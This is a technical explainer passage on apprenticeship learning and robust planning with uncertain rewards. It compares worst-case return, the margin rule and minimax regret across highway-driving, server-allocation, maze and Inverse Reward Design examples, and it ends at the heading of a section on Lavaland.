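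Because β is below 1, a feature loses more weight the better the latest policy does on it relative to the demonstrator. The next reward therefore puts relatively more weight on the features where the policy compared worst. Each adjustment is small. With γ = 0.9, three features and 4,450 rounds, if a policy beats the demonstrator by 2 on speed but falls short by 2 on collisions, the collision weight rises by about 0.2 percent relative to the speed weight.

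With probability at least 1 − δ, the final mixture satisfies

apprentice's return ≥ demonstrator's return + v* − ε,

provided that the number of rounds T and the number of recordings m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / [2(ε′(1 − γ))²] and m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))².

Here ε′ is at most a third of what remains of ε after allowing for other errors, such as approximate policies, shortened recordings and features that cannot express the true reward exactly. Without those errors, the algorithm needs about 4,450 rounds for 3 features and 16,800 for 64 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 1. This bound grows only with ln k, while Abbeel and Ng's grows in proportion to k ln k. The formula for recordings gives about 8,600 for 95 percent confidence with three features. Syed and Schapire think their better bound on recordings also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method, so they don't claim to need fewer recordings.

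With no demonstrator, the same algorithm runs with μ_E set to zero and maximizes worst-case return. The method also needs the environment's transition probabilities. If these are unknown, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating them from the recordings and treating any action the demonstrator rarely took as leading to a "dead state", which adds pessimism about transitions to the existing pessimism about rewards.

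### Three kinds of teaching

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL on a three-lane highway with randomly generated traffic. The collision feature is 0 during contact with another car, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass, and each is 1/2 otherwise. The speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three available speeds. The "fast" demonstrator drives at top speed and is indifferent to collisions. The "bad" one drives as slowly as possible and tries to hit cars and leave the road. In the table, the matching apprentice uses Abbeel and Ng's method, and the other apprentices use MWAL.

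| Demonstrator | Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-roads per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | demonstrator | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | matching apprentice | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Fast | margin apprentice | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad | demonstrator | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | matching apprentice | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Bad | margin apprentice | medium | 0 | 0 |
| None | worst-case-return apprentice | medium | 0 | 0 |

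The bad demonstrator does not harm the margin apprentice, because driving at medium speed without collisions beats that demonstrator on all three features. The fast demonstrator leaves the apprentice worse off than having no demonstrator. After watching it, the apprentice hits another car every two seconds, even though it finds a collision-free policy without a demonstrator.

*Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (Syed, 2010) explains both cases. If the apprentice slowed down after watching the fast driver, the adversary could put all the weight on speed, and the apprentice would do worse than the demonstrator. If there is no demonstrator and the apprentice drives faster than medium speed, it cannot be certain of avoiding every car, so the adversary would put all the weight on collisions.

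The margin rule does not fully account for the apprentice's improvement on the fast driver. That driver already has the highest possible speed total, so no policy can beat it on every feature and v* is zero. Copying the driver, collisions included, would also solve the game, so the guarantee does not imply the drop from 1.1 to 0.5 collisions per second. MWAL does better because it searches using only positive weights, and a policy that is optimal for positive weights cannot be dominated. Driving fast with 1.1 collisions per second is dominated by driving fast with 0.5, so an exact version of step 3 would never produce the driver's policy.

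The result is similar without a demonstrator. Safe driving at low speed earns 1/2 per step on every feature, while at medium speed it earns 3/4 on speed and 1/2 on the others. Both have a minimum of 1/2, so worst-case return ranks them equally. Medium speed is preferable only because it is better on speed and no worse on any other feature.

### Why the cautious result depends on the units

On the simulator's scale, even the slowest driving scores as high on speed as perfect driving scores on avoiding collisions. The adversary therefore never gains by moving weight from collisions to speed, whatever the apprentice does. This changes if the designer chooses different units, for example by halving the speed feature so that its values are 1/4, 3/8 and 1/2 and all three features have the same maximum. The example here uses only the two MWAL policies from the table and assumes ten time steps per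 second, as in Abbeel and Ng's simulator. The fast policy is then in contact with another car on one step in twenty, so its collision feature averages 0.475.

| Policy | Speed, halved | Collision | Off-road | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, no collisions | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Fast, 0.5 collisions per second | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.475 |

Worst-case return now favours the fast policy, and the best mixture of the two policies drives fast in five runs out of six. Shrinking the speed values makes the apprentice drive faster because speed is now the feature on which a careful driver scores worst. Syed asks what would happen if the designer measured speed in kilometres rather than miles per hour, and uses a small game to show that rescaling features can change the maximin solution.

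Minimax regret can lead to driving that is just as reckless here. Regret is convex in w, so over this reward set it is largest when all the weight is on one feature. A policy's largest regret is therefore its largest shortfall from the best attainable total on any single feature. All three rules thus maximize the smallest difference μ_i(π) − r_i, where r is zero for worst-case return, μ_E for the margin, and the list of best attainable totals for regret.

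On the original scale, the medium policy falls short of the best speed by 0.25 per step, and the fast policy falls short of the best collision score by 0.025. If only these two policies can be mixed, the minimax-regret mixture uses the fast policy in ten runs out of eleven. Halving the speed feature lowers this to five runs out of six, the same as for worst-case return, because every feature then has the same best attainable total.

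The reward set includes rewards that depend only on speed, and it gives one step of contact the same importance as two steps at medium rather than top speed, so these calculations don't justify driving into cars. A designer who thinks collisions are far worse has to rescale the collision feature or remove the speed-only weights from W. In the published experiment, worst-case return gave a sensible answer without either change, but only because of the chosen feature values.

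### When the signs are unknown

The margin apprentice can improve on a demonstrator only on features where the designer knows whether more or less is better. Listing every feature with its negation makes copying the safest choice, and Syed proves that this holds for each feature separately. If the apprentice differed from the demonstrator on a feature listed with both signs, the worst-case margin would be negative. Since v* is never negative, the apprentice must match the demonstrator exactly on that feature.

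Doubling every feature therefore forces v* to zero, as Syed and Schapire observe. A designer who is unsure about only a few features can double those and leave the apprentice free to improve on the rest. On the highway, a designer might be sure that collisions are bad but unsure which lane is better. The apprentice would then divide its time between lanes as the demonstrator does while trying to hit fewer cars.

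Very detailed features also force the apprentice to copy the demonstrator, even without negations. Syed and colleagues observe that if each state-action pair has its own feature, the apprentice has essentially no information about which policies are better. The discounted visits to all pairs add up to 1/(1 − γ) under every policy, so the apprentice cannot visit one pair more often without visiting another less. If we subtract the demonstrator's visits from the apprentice's for each pair, the smallest difference is zero when the apprentice copies the visits exactly and negative otherwise.

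Without a demonstrator, doubling the features makes worst-case return almost useless. A policy's worst-case return becomes the negative of its largest feature total in absolute value. On the highway, that total is always speed, because the speed feature is at least 1/2 per step and the other two never exceed 1/2. An apprentice that drives slowly therefore has the best possible worst-case return, however many cars it hits.

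### Weights in a ball

The same pattern appears in a simpler form when W contains every weight vector of Euclidean length at most 1. This set includes every direction, so it gives no information about which features are good. The lowest value of w·x over W is −‖x‖, which the adversary achieves by choosing the unit vector opposite to x. The three objectives follow from this minimum.

For worst-case return, the adversary can reduce a policy's return to −‖μ(π)‖, so the best policy is the one whose feature expectations are nearest zero. *Discovering a set of policies for the worst case reward* (Zahavy, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) gives this solution for apprenticeship learning without a demonstrator.

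The margin's lowest value is −‖μ(π) − μ_E‖, so the best policy matches μ_E. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (Shani, Zahavy and Mannor, 2021) uses this step to show that the game over a ball is equivalent to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching. The paper also calls the apprentice's accumulated worst-case shortfall from the demonstrator "regret", although this shortfall is a margin with the sign reversed.

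For minimax regret, the adversary chooses both w and a rival policy π′. Taking the maximum over w first gives

max over w, π′ of w·(μ(π′) − μ(π)) = max over π′ of ‖μ(π′) − μ(π)‖.

A policy's largest regret is its distance from the farthest attainable point, so the best policy is at the centre of the smallest ball that encloses the attainable set. If distance is Euclidean and the apprentice can mix policies, some mixture always reaches that centre.

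These points are easy to locate in the first example, the cleaning robot, where the attainable set is a triangle with corners at the hallway (0, 0), the kitchen (9, 0) and the study (0, 9). Suppose the demonstrator goes to the kitchen.

| Policy | Chosen by | Worst-case return | Worst-case margin | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the hallway | worst-case return | 0 | −9 | 9 |
| Go to the kitchen | margin | −9 | 0 | 12.73 |
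| Toss a coin between the rooms | minimax regret | −6.36 | −6.36 | 6.36 |

None of these policies is attractive. The hallway policy does nothing, the kitchen policy has the highest possible regret, and the coin toss ignores the demonstrator. Here the demonstration affects only the point of comparison in the margin rule and removes no weights from W. If the apprentice also removed every weight vector under which the demonstrator was not optimal, going to the kitchen would solve all three problems, as shown for the two routes.

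A further problem with worst-case return is that it depends on where the designer set the zero of each feature. At γ = 0.9 and ten steps per second, the bad highway driver has totals of about 5 for speed, 3.9 for collisions and 1 for staying on the road, a vector of length 6.4. The careful medium-speed driver has totals of 7.5, 5 and 5, a vector of length 10.3. Over the ball of weights, worst-case return ranks the driver who hits cars higher because that driver's vector is shorter. If the designer had instead recorded 1/2 for contact or grass and 0 otherwise, a slow and careful driver would have had the shortest vector. Neither encoding indicates whether collisions are good or bad. As on the two routes, moving the zero point does not affect the other two rules.

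Zahavy and colleagues find a use for the solution nearest zero. When the features measure how often the agent visits each state, the shortest vector spreads visits equally across states, which they interpret as diversity. They then change the problem so that the agent prepares a set of policies in advance, sees the true reward and picks the best policy in the set, a choice an apprentice cannot make if it never sees the reward.

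### Linear programs and adversarial networks

Syed and colleagues eliminated MWAL's many rounds by solving for the policy directly. Their method, LPAL (linear programming apprenticeship learning), uses a variable x(s, a) for the expected discounted number of times the apprentice takes action a in state s. Linear constraints make the visits to each state equal its starting probability plus the discounted flow into it. The program maximizes another variable, B, which cannot exceed the apprentice's advantage over the demonstrator on any feature. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability of each action there. The result is a stationary policy with the same kind of guarantee as MWAL, and the apprentice no longer has to draw a policy at the start of each run.

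Syed reports that on a 48-by-48 grid with one feature per square, MWAL took 2,321 seconds to reach 95 percent of the demonstrator's return, while LPAL took 11. But LPAL did worse when the demonstrators were poor. Syed created three drivers, each optimal on one highway feature and mediocre on the others, and evaluated the apprentices on 10,000 random weight vectors.

| Demonstrator is best at | Demonstrator's average return | LPAL | MWAL |
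|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoiding collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Staying on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

No policy can beat any of these demonstrators on every feature, so v* is zero and all the gains in the table exceed the guarantee. LPAL maximizes only the smallest advantage, and its solver can return any policy that achieves this maximum. This also matters when a demonstration leaves a cost unclear. Syed speculates that MWAL does better because it tends towards lexicographic solutions, which make the smallest advantage as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. That fits the results with the fast driver, where copying the driver would have met the guarantee but the algorithm found a better policy.

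Later methods gave the adversary far more freedom. Generative adversarial imitation learning, or GAIL, which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, replaces the short list of features with a neural network. Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, show how it descends from the margin game. They start with an apprentice that minimizes its worst-case cost relative to the demonstrator over a class of cost functions. They then replace the hard limit on that class with a penalty that depends on the cost function. With GAIL's choice of penalty, the problem becomes

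min over π of max over D of [ E_π log D(s, a) + E_demonstrator log(1 − D(s, a)) ].

The network D learns to recognize the apprentice's state-action pairs, and the apprentice learns to produce pairs that resemble the demonstrator's. This is close to Arbital's interpretation of Abbeel and Ng's method, with a neural network as the classifier.

GAIL therefore still optimizes against a relative worst case, but without prior knowledge of signs. D can detect any difference from the demonstrator's pattern of visits, so the apprentice is not rewarded for improving on the demonstrator. This is an advantage for Bhattacharyya and colleagues, who want realistic human drivers for simulations that test autonomous cars. A simulated driver who is better than a human would defeat that purpose. Even so, they found it useful to reintroduce knowledge of driving in a variant that modifies the reward signal.

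The older methods also required a lot of computation, because both MWAL and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solve a complete MDP in every round. Shani and colleagues instead let the apprentice and the adversary each take a small step at a time. They prove that the apprentice's accumulated shortfall from the demonstrator grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, apart from an error due to limited demonstrations. A neural-network version performed about as well as GAIL on continuous control tasks.

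### Adding a guess about the cost

Knowing the sign of every feature is one kind of prior knowledge, and Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, use another. The designer supplies a rough guess ĉ of the cost of each state-action pair, which can be wrong. The method then looks for a cost function c that minimizes

α‖c − ĉ‖² + (the demonstrator's regret under c),

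and the apprentice's policy is optimal for the chosen c. The number α says how much the designer trusts the guess. At α = 0 only the demonstrator's smallest regret remains, which is the value of the margin game, so the older form of apprenticeship learning is a special case.

The effect of α is easier to see from the apprentice's side. Let x and x_E be the discounted visit frequencies of the apprentice and the demonstrator. If the limits on c do not bind, solving for the adversary's best cost function leaves the apprentice to maximize

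ĉ·(x_E − x) − ‖x − x_E‖²/(4α).

The first term measures how much better the apprentice does than the demonstrator if the guess is right, and the second penalizes behaving differently from the demonstrator. A small α makes the penalty heavy, so the apprentice copies the demonstrator, while a large α lets it mostly optimize the designer's guess. The compromise doesn't require a list of features with known signs, but the designer has to choose α, and Junca and Leiva leave the criterion for choosing it as an open problem.

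One experiment uses a shop that stocks up to 15 units of a product and sells about 10 per period. Each unit costs 3 to order and 0.5 to hold, and sells for 15, so the best policy is to restock to 14 units. The demonstrator acts as if ordering cost 5 and holding cost 8, and keeps too little stock. The designer guesses 4 for ordering, 2 for holding and 14 for the price. With α = 0.1, the apprentice learns the optimal policy except at the five highest stock levels, where it orders one or two units.

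The apprentice's inferred costs were less accurate than its policy. They were 3.4 for ordering, 2.3 for holding and 14.1 for the price, so the holding cost was further from the true value than the designer's guess. In another test, where Junca and Leiva supplied the true costs as the guess, the apprentice outperformed the same demonstrator at every value of α that they report. A more demanding grid test used a guess that marked only half of the obstacles and half of the goals. A moderate α brought the inferred costs closer to the true ones, but a large α led the method to overlook obstacles missing from the guess. At the smaller values, 0.001 and 0.005, the apprentice's policy stayed close to the one it had learned with no guess.

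## Allocating computing resources with a partly known reward

Regan and Boutilier's planner has only a range for each reward, which it can narrow by asking questions, whereas Junca and Leiva's designer supplied a single rough guess for each cost. Regan and Boutilier's main application, first presented in 2009, is a computer system that moves resources between application servers as client demand changes. There is no convenient formula for what a server gains from an extra unit of resources, and a server needs intensive optimization and simulation to work out the value of even one allocation. Because each question takes so much computation, the planner has to choose a good policy while most of the rewards are still known only imprecisely.

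Their experiments have no demonstrator, and so no margin to maximize. They compare minimax regret with maximin.

### One spare unit

Suppose a planner can give one spare unit to server A, which would gain between 4 and 5 from it, or to server B, which would gain between 3 and 12. Maximin chooses A, because 4 is more than 3. Regan and Boutilier object that a policy deserves a penalty under a reward only if another policy does better under that same reward. Choosing B loses at most 2, when B gains 3 and A would have gained 5. Choosing A can lose 8, when A gains 4 and B would have gained 12. Minimax regret gives the unit to B with probability 0.8, which limits the expected loss to 1.6.

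Maximin ignores the upper ends of the ranges. No policy can visit a state-action pair a negative number of times, so when the ranges are independent, the adversary sets every reward to its lower bound. Maximin is then ordinary planning with the lower bounds, and B's upper bound could be 12 or 1,200 without changing the choice. With an upper bound of 1,200, however, minimax regret would choose B more than 99 percent of the time, even if someone had written 1,200 only to be safe. Anyone who uses minimax regret therefore needs to set the upper bounds as carefully as the lower ones.

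### Computing the policy

Let x list how often the planner's policy visits each state-action pair, discounted as before, and let y do the same for a rival policy. Under a reward r the two policies earn r·x and r·y. The planner wants the x with the smallest δ that satisfies

r·y − r·x ≤ δ for every reward r in W and every rival y.

This is an infinite list of conditions. Only the corners of W matter, and at each corner only the best rival, but 50 independent ranges already have 2^50 corners, or about 10^15. Regan and Boutilier therefore add conditions only as they need them:

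1. The master problem, a linear program, finds the x whose largest regret is smallest against the pairs (r, y) collected so far.
2. The subproblem finds the reward and rival that give this x its largest regret over all of W.
3. If the two regrets are equal, x is the minimax-regret policy. If not, the new pair joins the collection and the process repeats.

With the spare unit, suppose the planner starts by choosing A. The adversary picks gains of 4 for A and 12 for B, which gives a regret of 8. The master problem now includes only that case, so its solution is to choose B, with a calculated regret of 0. The adversary then picks gains of 5 for A and 3 for B, which gives a regret of 2. With both cases included, the solution is to choose B with probability 0.8, with a calculated regret of 1.6. The adversary can find no gains that give a higher regret, so the process stops after using two of the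 four corners.

In each round, the master's value is a lower bound on the minimax regret, and the adversary's value is an upper bound. A planner can therefore stop early, knowing that the gap between them limits how far from optimal the current policy can be. On random problems, this gap shrank quickly in the first rounds.

The master problem is easy because it is almost the standard linear program for an MDP. The two criteria differ in the adversary's problem. Under maximin, this problem is a linear minimization, which linear programming duality can turn into a maximization and merge with the planner's, so a single linear program solves the whole maximin problem.

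Under minimax regret, the adversary maximizes V(r) − r·x, where V(r) is the best return available under r. V(r) is the maximum of many linear functions, one for each rival, so it is convex. Convex functions are easy to minimize but can be hard to maximize, because many corners may be local maxima. Suppose the planner tosses a fair coin for the spare unit, and the adversary starts with A as the rival. The gains that maximize regret against this rival are 5 for A and 3 for B, for a regret of 1. A is also the best rival under those gains, so an adversary that alternately improves the reward and the rival stops there. It misses the gains of 4 for A and 12 for B, where the regret is 4.

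The mixed integer program avoids this problem. Its yes-or-no variables record which action the rival takes in each state. The rival's value in a state cannot exceed the value of the action it takes there, and a large constant switches that limit off for the other actions. Computing time grows so steeply with the number of states that the exact method works only for small problems.

Regan and Boutilier also try a linear relaxation, which lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. Part of the large constant can then be included in the rival's value, making that value unreliable. The selected reward still belongs to W, however, so solving the ordinary MDP for that reward gives a regret the planner could suffer. The average error in minimax regret was well under 10 percent. But the relaxed program can miss a worse reward, so if it finds none, the planner has a lower bound on minimax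 regret and no guarantee about its own policy.

### Better policies or better questions?

Each question in the experiments tests the midpoint of one state-action pair's reward range, so either answer halves the range. Regan and Boutilier test two rules for choosing the pair. "Halve largest gap" picks the pair with the widest range. "Current solution" multiplies each range's width by how often the current policy visits the pair, and picks the pair with the largest product. Under minimax regret, it uses the visit frequency of either the current policy or the adversary's rival policy, whichever is larger. Pairing each rule with each of the two criteria gives four procedures.

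The first test used 20 random problems, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. Minimax regret with current-solution questions found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions on average. It needed more questions to prove that the policy was good, and reached a maximum regret of zero in fewer than 100. It asked no questions about most state-action pairs and as many as eight about a few.

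The effect of the criterion is clearest under the halve largest gap rule, which ignores the current policy, so the answers and the resulting reward set are the same for both criteria. Regan and Boutilier report that the minimax-regret policies had much lower true regret, which is the loss under the reward that generated the answers, than the maximin policies. Comparing true regret gives better evidence than comparing maximum regret, which minimax regret minimises by definition. The comparison still somewhat favours minimax regret, because the experimenters drew the true rewards at random, and rewards drawn this way would rarely all be at their lower bounds.

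More surprisingly, minimax regret with current-solution questions had a higher worst-case return than either maximin procedure, except at the very start. No policy has a higher worst-case return than the maximin policy on the same reward set, so the reward sets must have differed. Better questions had raised the lower bounds that mattered for the worst-case return.

Under minimax regret, the current solution strategy reduced regret faster than halve largest gap, although its questions revealed less about the reward overall. They left the combined width of the ranges at 67.8 percent of its original value, compared with 15.6 percent for halve largest gap. Current solution was faster because it did not ask about ranges that had little influence on the choice of policy.

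The choice of criterion can also lead the planner to ask unhelpful questions, as happens with the spare unit. Maximin gives the unit to A, so under the current-solution rule the planner asks only about A. The answers can raise A's lower bound but never reduce it, so A remains the maximin choice and the planner never asks about B. Under minimax regret and the same rule, the planner first asks whether B would gain at least 7.5. If the answer is yes, the allocation is decided; if no, minimax regret falls from 1.6 to 1.27.

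In the server problem, two servers share three indivisible units, and each server has three levels of demand. The nine combinations of demand and ten allocations make 90 states, and the actions are the ten possible new allocations. The reward is the servers' combined utility minus a penalty for taking units away from them. Minimax regret with current-solution questions reduced both maximum and true regret almost to zero after 200 questions. Its questions covered 106.5 of the 900 state-action pairs on average, or 12 percent. Maximin's questions, chosen by the same rule, covered just over 68 percent, which takes at least 612 questions.

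The difference between 12 and 68 percent combines both effects, because the current-solution rule takes its weights from whichever policy the criterion produces, and only the minimax-regret version also uses a rival policy to find pairs worth asking about. The maximum regrets came from the linear relaxation, so "almost zero" is an estimate and not a proven limit. The simulated servers always answered correctly, but Regan and Boutilier warn that people may confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value. One such mistake could remove the true reward from W.

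### Where the difficulty comes from

*On the complexity of minmax regret linear programming* (2005) proved that minimizing maximum regret is strongly NP-hard for linear programs whose objective coefficients have independent ranges. No known method solves every such problem in polynomial time, and "strongly" means the problem stays hard even when its numbers are small. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, credit Xu and Mannor with proving NP-hardness for MDPs with uncertain rewards.

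How hard it is to compute the minimax-regret policy depends on how the designer describes W. If W consists of the averages of a short list of rewards, as with the two routes, the planner can solve one ordinary MDP for each listed reward and then find the policy with a single linear program. The computation is harder when the designer describes W with inequalities, because a few inequalities can create an enormous number of corners.

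Regan and Boutilier reduce the work by listing the nondominated policies, which are the policies that are optimal under at least one reward in W. The adversary's rival always comes from this list. Once the rival is fixed, finding the most damaging reward is a linear program, so a series of small linear programs can replace the mixed integer program. On very small problems this took roughly a tenth of the time. Making the list is the expensive part, and its length depends mainly on how many numbers describe the reward. With 64 states, the averages were:

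| Numbers describing the reward | Nondominated policies | Time to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

The number of states mattered far less. When the reward depended on two yes-or-no attributes, going from 4 states to 64 increased the average list only from about 3 policies to 11. An apprentice can therefore use minimax regret in a fairly large environment if the reward has only a few features, but may struggle even in a small one if every state-action pair has its own feature.

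A partial list of nondominated policies is often enough. If, for every reward in W, the best policy on the list comes within ε of the best available return, the policy computed from the list has a maximum regret at most 2ε above the minimum. *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) also speeds up the listing. Each nondominated policy is optimal in its own region of W, and the algorithm steps from each region to its neighbours. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of policies on the list. With four reward dimensions and 64 states, an approximate version brought the error below 1 percent in 32.5 seconds, a level the earlier method did not reach in 20 minutes.

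Questions also help with the computation, because each answer shrinks W and some policies on the list are no longer optimal for any reward left in it. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier remove those policies while waiting for the next answer and add more relevant ones. They simulated a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. The reward has 12 unknown values, which depend on how a caregiver weighs finishing the task against delays and intrusive prompts. The system found an optimal policy after about 60 questions when the list was updated, whereas with a fixed list the bound on regret stalled at about 18 percent of its starting value after 40.

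Regan and Boutilier reject dynamic programming, which works through an MDP one step at a time, as a shortcut because it would let the adversary choose a different reward at every step. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) revisit dynamic programming in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*. They write regret as a sum of losses, each measuring how much worse the chosen action is than the best one if the agent acts optimally afterwards. An adversary responds to each action by choosing the costs and transitions for that step.

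Rigter and colleagues describe this method as exact when the uncertainties at different state-action pairs are independent. The spare unit is a counterexample if the planner may randomize. An adversary that sees the chosen server first can impose a regret of 8 on A or 2 on B, so the planner does best by always choosing B, with a regret of 2. The true minimax regret is 1.6, because the adversary should have to fix the gains before the planner draws a server. For dependent uncertainties, Rigter and colleagues make the adversary keep its choice for n steps. Larger values of n gave substantially better policies but increased computation time.

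Uncertain transitions make the problem harder. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that checking whether a given policy keeps its regret below a threshold is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as showing that a logical formula has no solution. This holds even when the uncertainties are independent and no state can recur. If states can recur, the adversary's best choice may not be at a corner of the uncertainty set. In one of the paper's examples, the largest gap between two policies occurs at a transition probability of 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54.

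In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026) mainly propose preparing several policies and choosing among them once the agent learns more about its environment. They study the case in which the agent learns the true MDP shortly before it acts. They prove that finding even one minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when the MDPs have different transitions and only deterministic, memoryless policies are allowed. The proof therefore does not cover finding a randomized policy for a short list of rewards, which one linear program can do.

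Lutz and colleagues also give an exact search algorithm, KAPS. Within five minutes, it proved its single policy optimal on 9 of 13 test problems, compared with 3 for an existing mixed integer method. Adding a second policy always reduced regret the most, and in two of the six kinds of problem it eliminated regret. With the spare unit, preparing both "always A" and "always B" would also leave no regret if the planner learned the gains before acting. An apprentice that never learns the reward cannot choose between the prepared policies this way, so someone would need to answer a question or pick a policy for it.

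### When every policy does badly

Regan and Boutilier's argument is strongest when W contains a reward under which every policy earns little. Suppose W consists of all weighted averages of two rewards. Under the first, the spare unit earns 9 at server A and 3 at server B. Under the second, it earns 1 at A and 1.1 at B. Maximin assigns the unit to B, which earns 0.1 more than A if the second reward is true but 6 less if the first is. Minimax regret assigns it to A about 98 percent of the time. If both servers earned 1 under the second reward, either choice would be optimal under maximin, even though choosing B could lose 6 that choosing A would avoid. As Engelen and colleagues put it for uncertain transitions, worst-case value does not distinguish a poor policy from a case that is hard for every policy.

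Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) analyse this failure in Appendix K of *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In their setting, the environment is uncertain rather than the reward. In one environment, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese, since this rarely loses it any reward during training. An adversary that maximizes regret moves the cheese elsewhere, where a mouse that ignores the cheese loses a great deal of reward.

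An adversary that minimizes return can lower it by walling off the cheese. Suppose the best return attainable in the worst mazes is M. The theorem in the appendix shows that some maximin policy earns, in every other maze, only the lowest attainable return that is at least M. If the cheese is out of reach in even one maze, M is zero, so a mouse that never finds any cheese is optimal under maximin.

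Abdel Sadek and colleagues then took three training methods designed to find mazes with high regret and changed them to look for mazes with low returns instead. For most training mixtures, around 80 percent of the mazes the adversary collected were unsolvable, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary mazes with cheese in the corner. The trained mice did badly even in ordinary mazes. The researchers think this was mainly because the mice never received any reward, so had nothing to learn from. An exact planner would not have this training problem, so the theorem is better evidence against maximin itself than the experiment is.

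The theorem only partly applies to apprentices. The mouse's policy can depend on the maze, so one policy can be optimal in every maze, and minimax regret can reach zero. An apprentice cannot see which reward is true, so it usually has to compromise between the possible rewards. But a reward set can easily contain the equivalent of a walled-off maze, such as a reward of −1 at every step. If no policy can earn less than this under the other rewards, every policy has the same worst-case return, and maximin gives the apprentice no basis for choosing between policies.

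### Regret that no policy can avoid

Minimax regret can also leave choices open that ought to be easy. Suppose the planner has to assign the spare unit and also decide whether to leave another server on overnight. W consists of the averages of three rewards:

| Reward | Unit to A | Unit to B | Server on | Server off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| r2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| r3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

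Tossing a fair coin for the unit gives a regret of 5 under both r1 and r2, and no policy has a lower maximum regret. Regret under r3 cannot exceed 4, whatever the planner does overnight. Minimax regret therefore allows turning the server off, although leaving it on does not lower the return under r1 or r2 and earns 4 under r3. Maximin does better here because it requires leaving the server on, since turning it off would reduce the worst-case return from 4 to 0.

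Discarding dominated policies solves this version of the problem, but it does not help if W also includes a fourth reward, which is 1 for turning the server off and 0 for anything else. Neither overnight choice then dominates the other, and both are still optimal under minimax regret, although turning the server off risks a loss of 4 and leaving it on risks only 1. One remedy is to keep the coin toss and apply minimax regret again to the overnight choice. The planner would then leave the server on with probability 0.8, which gives a regret of 0.8 under each of the last two rewards.

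The problem takes this form because the rewards are alternatives, and only one of the two decisions matters under each. If every payoff had its own independent range, as in Regan and Boutilier's experiments, the adversary could choose payoffs that cause regret in both decisions at once. The two regrets would add up, so a better overnight choice would reduce the total.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, find the same fault in training methods like those used for the mazes, which again vary the environment. Once an agent has reduced its maximum regret as far as possible, the adversary supplies only environments where regret cannot fall further, so the agent stops learning in the others, even where it could still improve. Beukman and colleagues propose a stricter objective that selects among the minimax-regret policies, and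 a training algorithm called ReMiDi. In their experiments, ReMiDi kept learning after ordinary training against a regret-maximizing adversary had stalled.

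## Terrain the demonstrator never crossed

Regan and Boutilier's planner could ask about any reward it was unsure of. An apprentice in a new environment may encounter features that appear in none of its demonstrations and have nobody to ask about them. Two projects have tested worst-case return in this situation, one starting from a designer's reward function and the other from demonstrations. In both, the apprentice avoids the unfamiliar terrain. Whether it should do so depends partly on the decision rule and partly on how good or bad the designer assumes the terrain could be.

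### A reward written without lava in mind

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, imagine an engineer, Alice, programming a robot to reach a target. She expects only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for getting to the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which her reward does not penalize, so it may drive straight through if it takes the reward literally.

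Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward, which they call the proxy, as evidence about what she wants. She chose it because it led to good behaviour in the environment she had in mind, the training environment. Let φ̃ be the feature expectations of a robot that optimizes her proxy w̃ there. In their model, a designer whose true weights are w writes w̃ with a probability proportional to exp(β w·φ̃), where a higher β means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w:

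P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before anyone sees the proxy. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the proxies Alice could have written, where φ is the behaviour each would have produced. Without dividing by Z(w), weights that raise the return of every trajectory would look more likely than they are.

Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. Another sums over trajectories instead of proxies, which makes the calculation the same as inverse reinforcement learning from β imaginary demonstrations with feature totals φ̃. The robot that follows Alice's proxy in training thus replaces the demonstrator, and φ̃ replaces μ_E.

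No policy can reach lava in the training environment, so the lava entry is 0 in φ̃ and in the behaviour behind every alternative proxy. The lava weight therefore has no effect on exp(β w·φ̃) or on Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, seeing the proxy doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava. Rohin Shah points out in a comment on michaelcohen's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) that the inference only makes the robot uncertain about lava, whose expected reward is still 0, and that the robot avoids lava because it also plans cautiously. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), one referee asked what to do about the prior. That question matters most for lava, because the prior is the robot's only source of information about it.

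### Results in Lavaland

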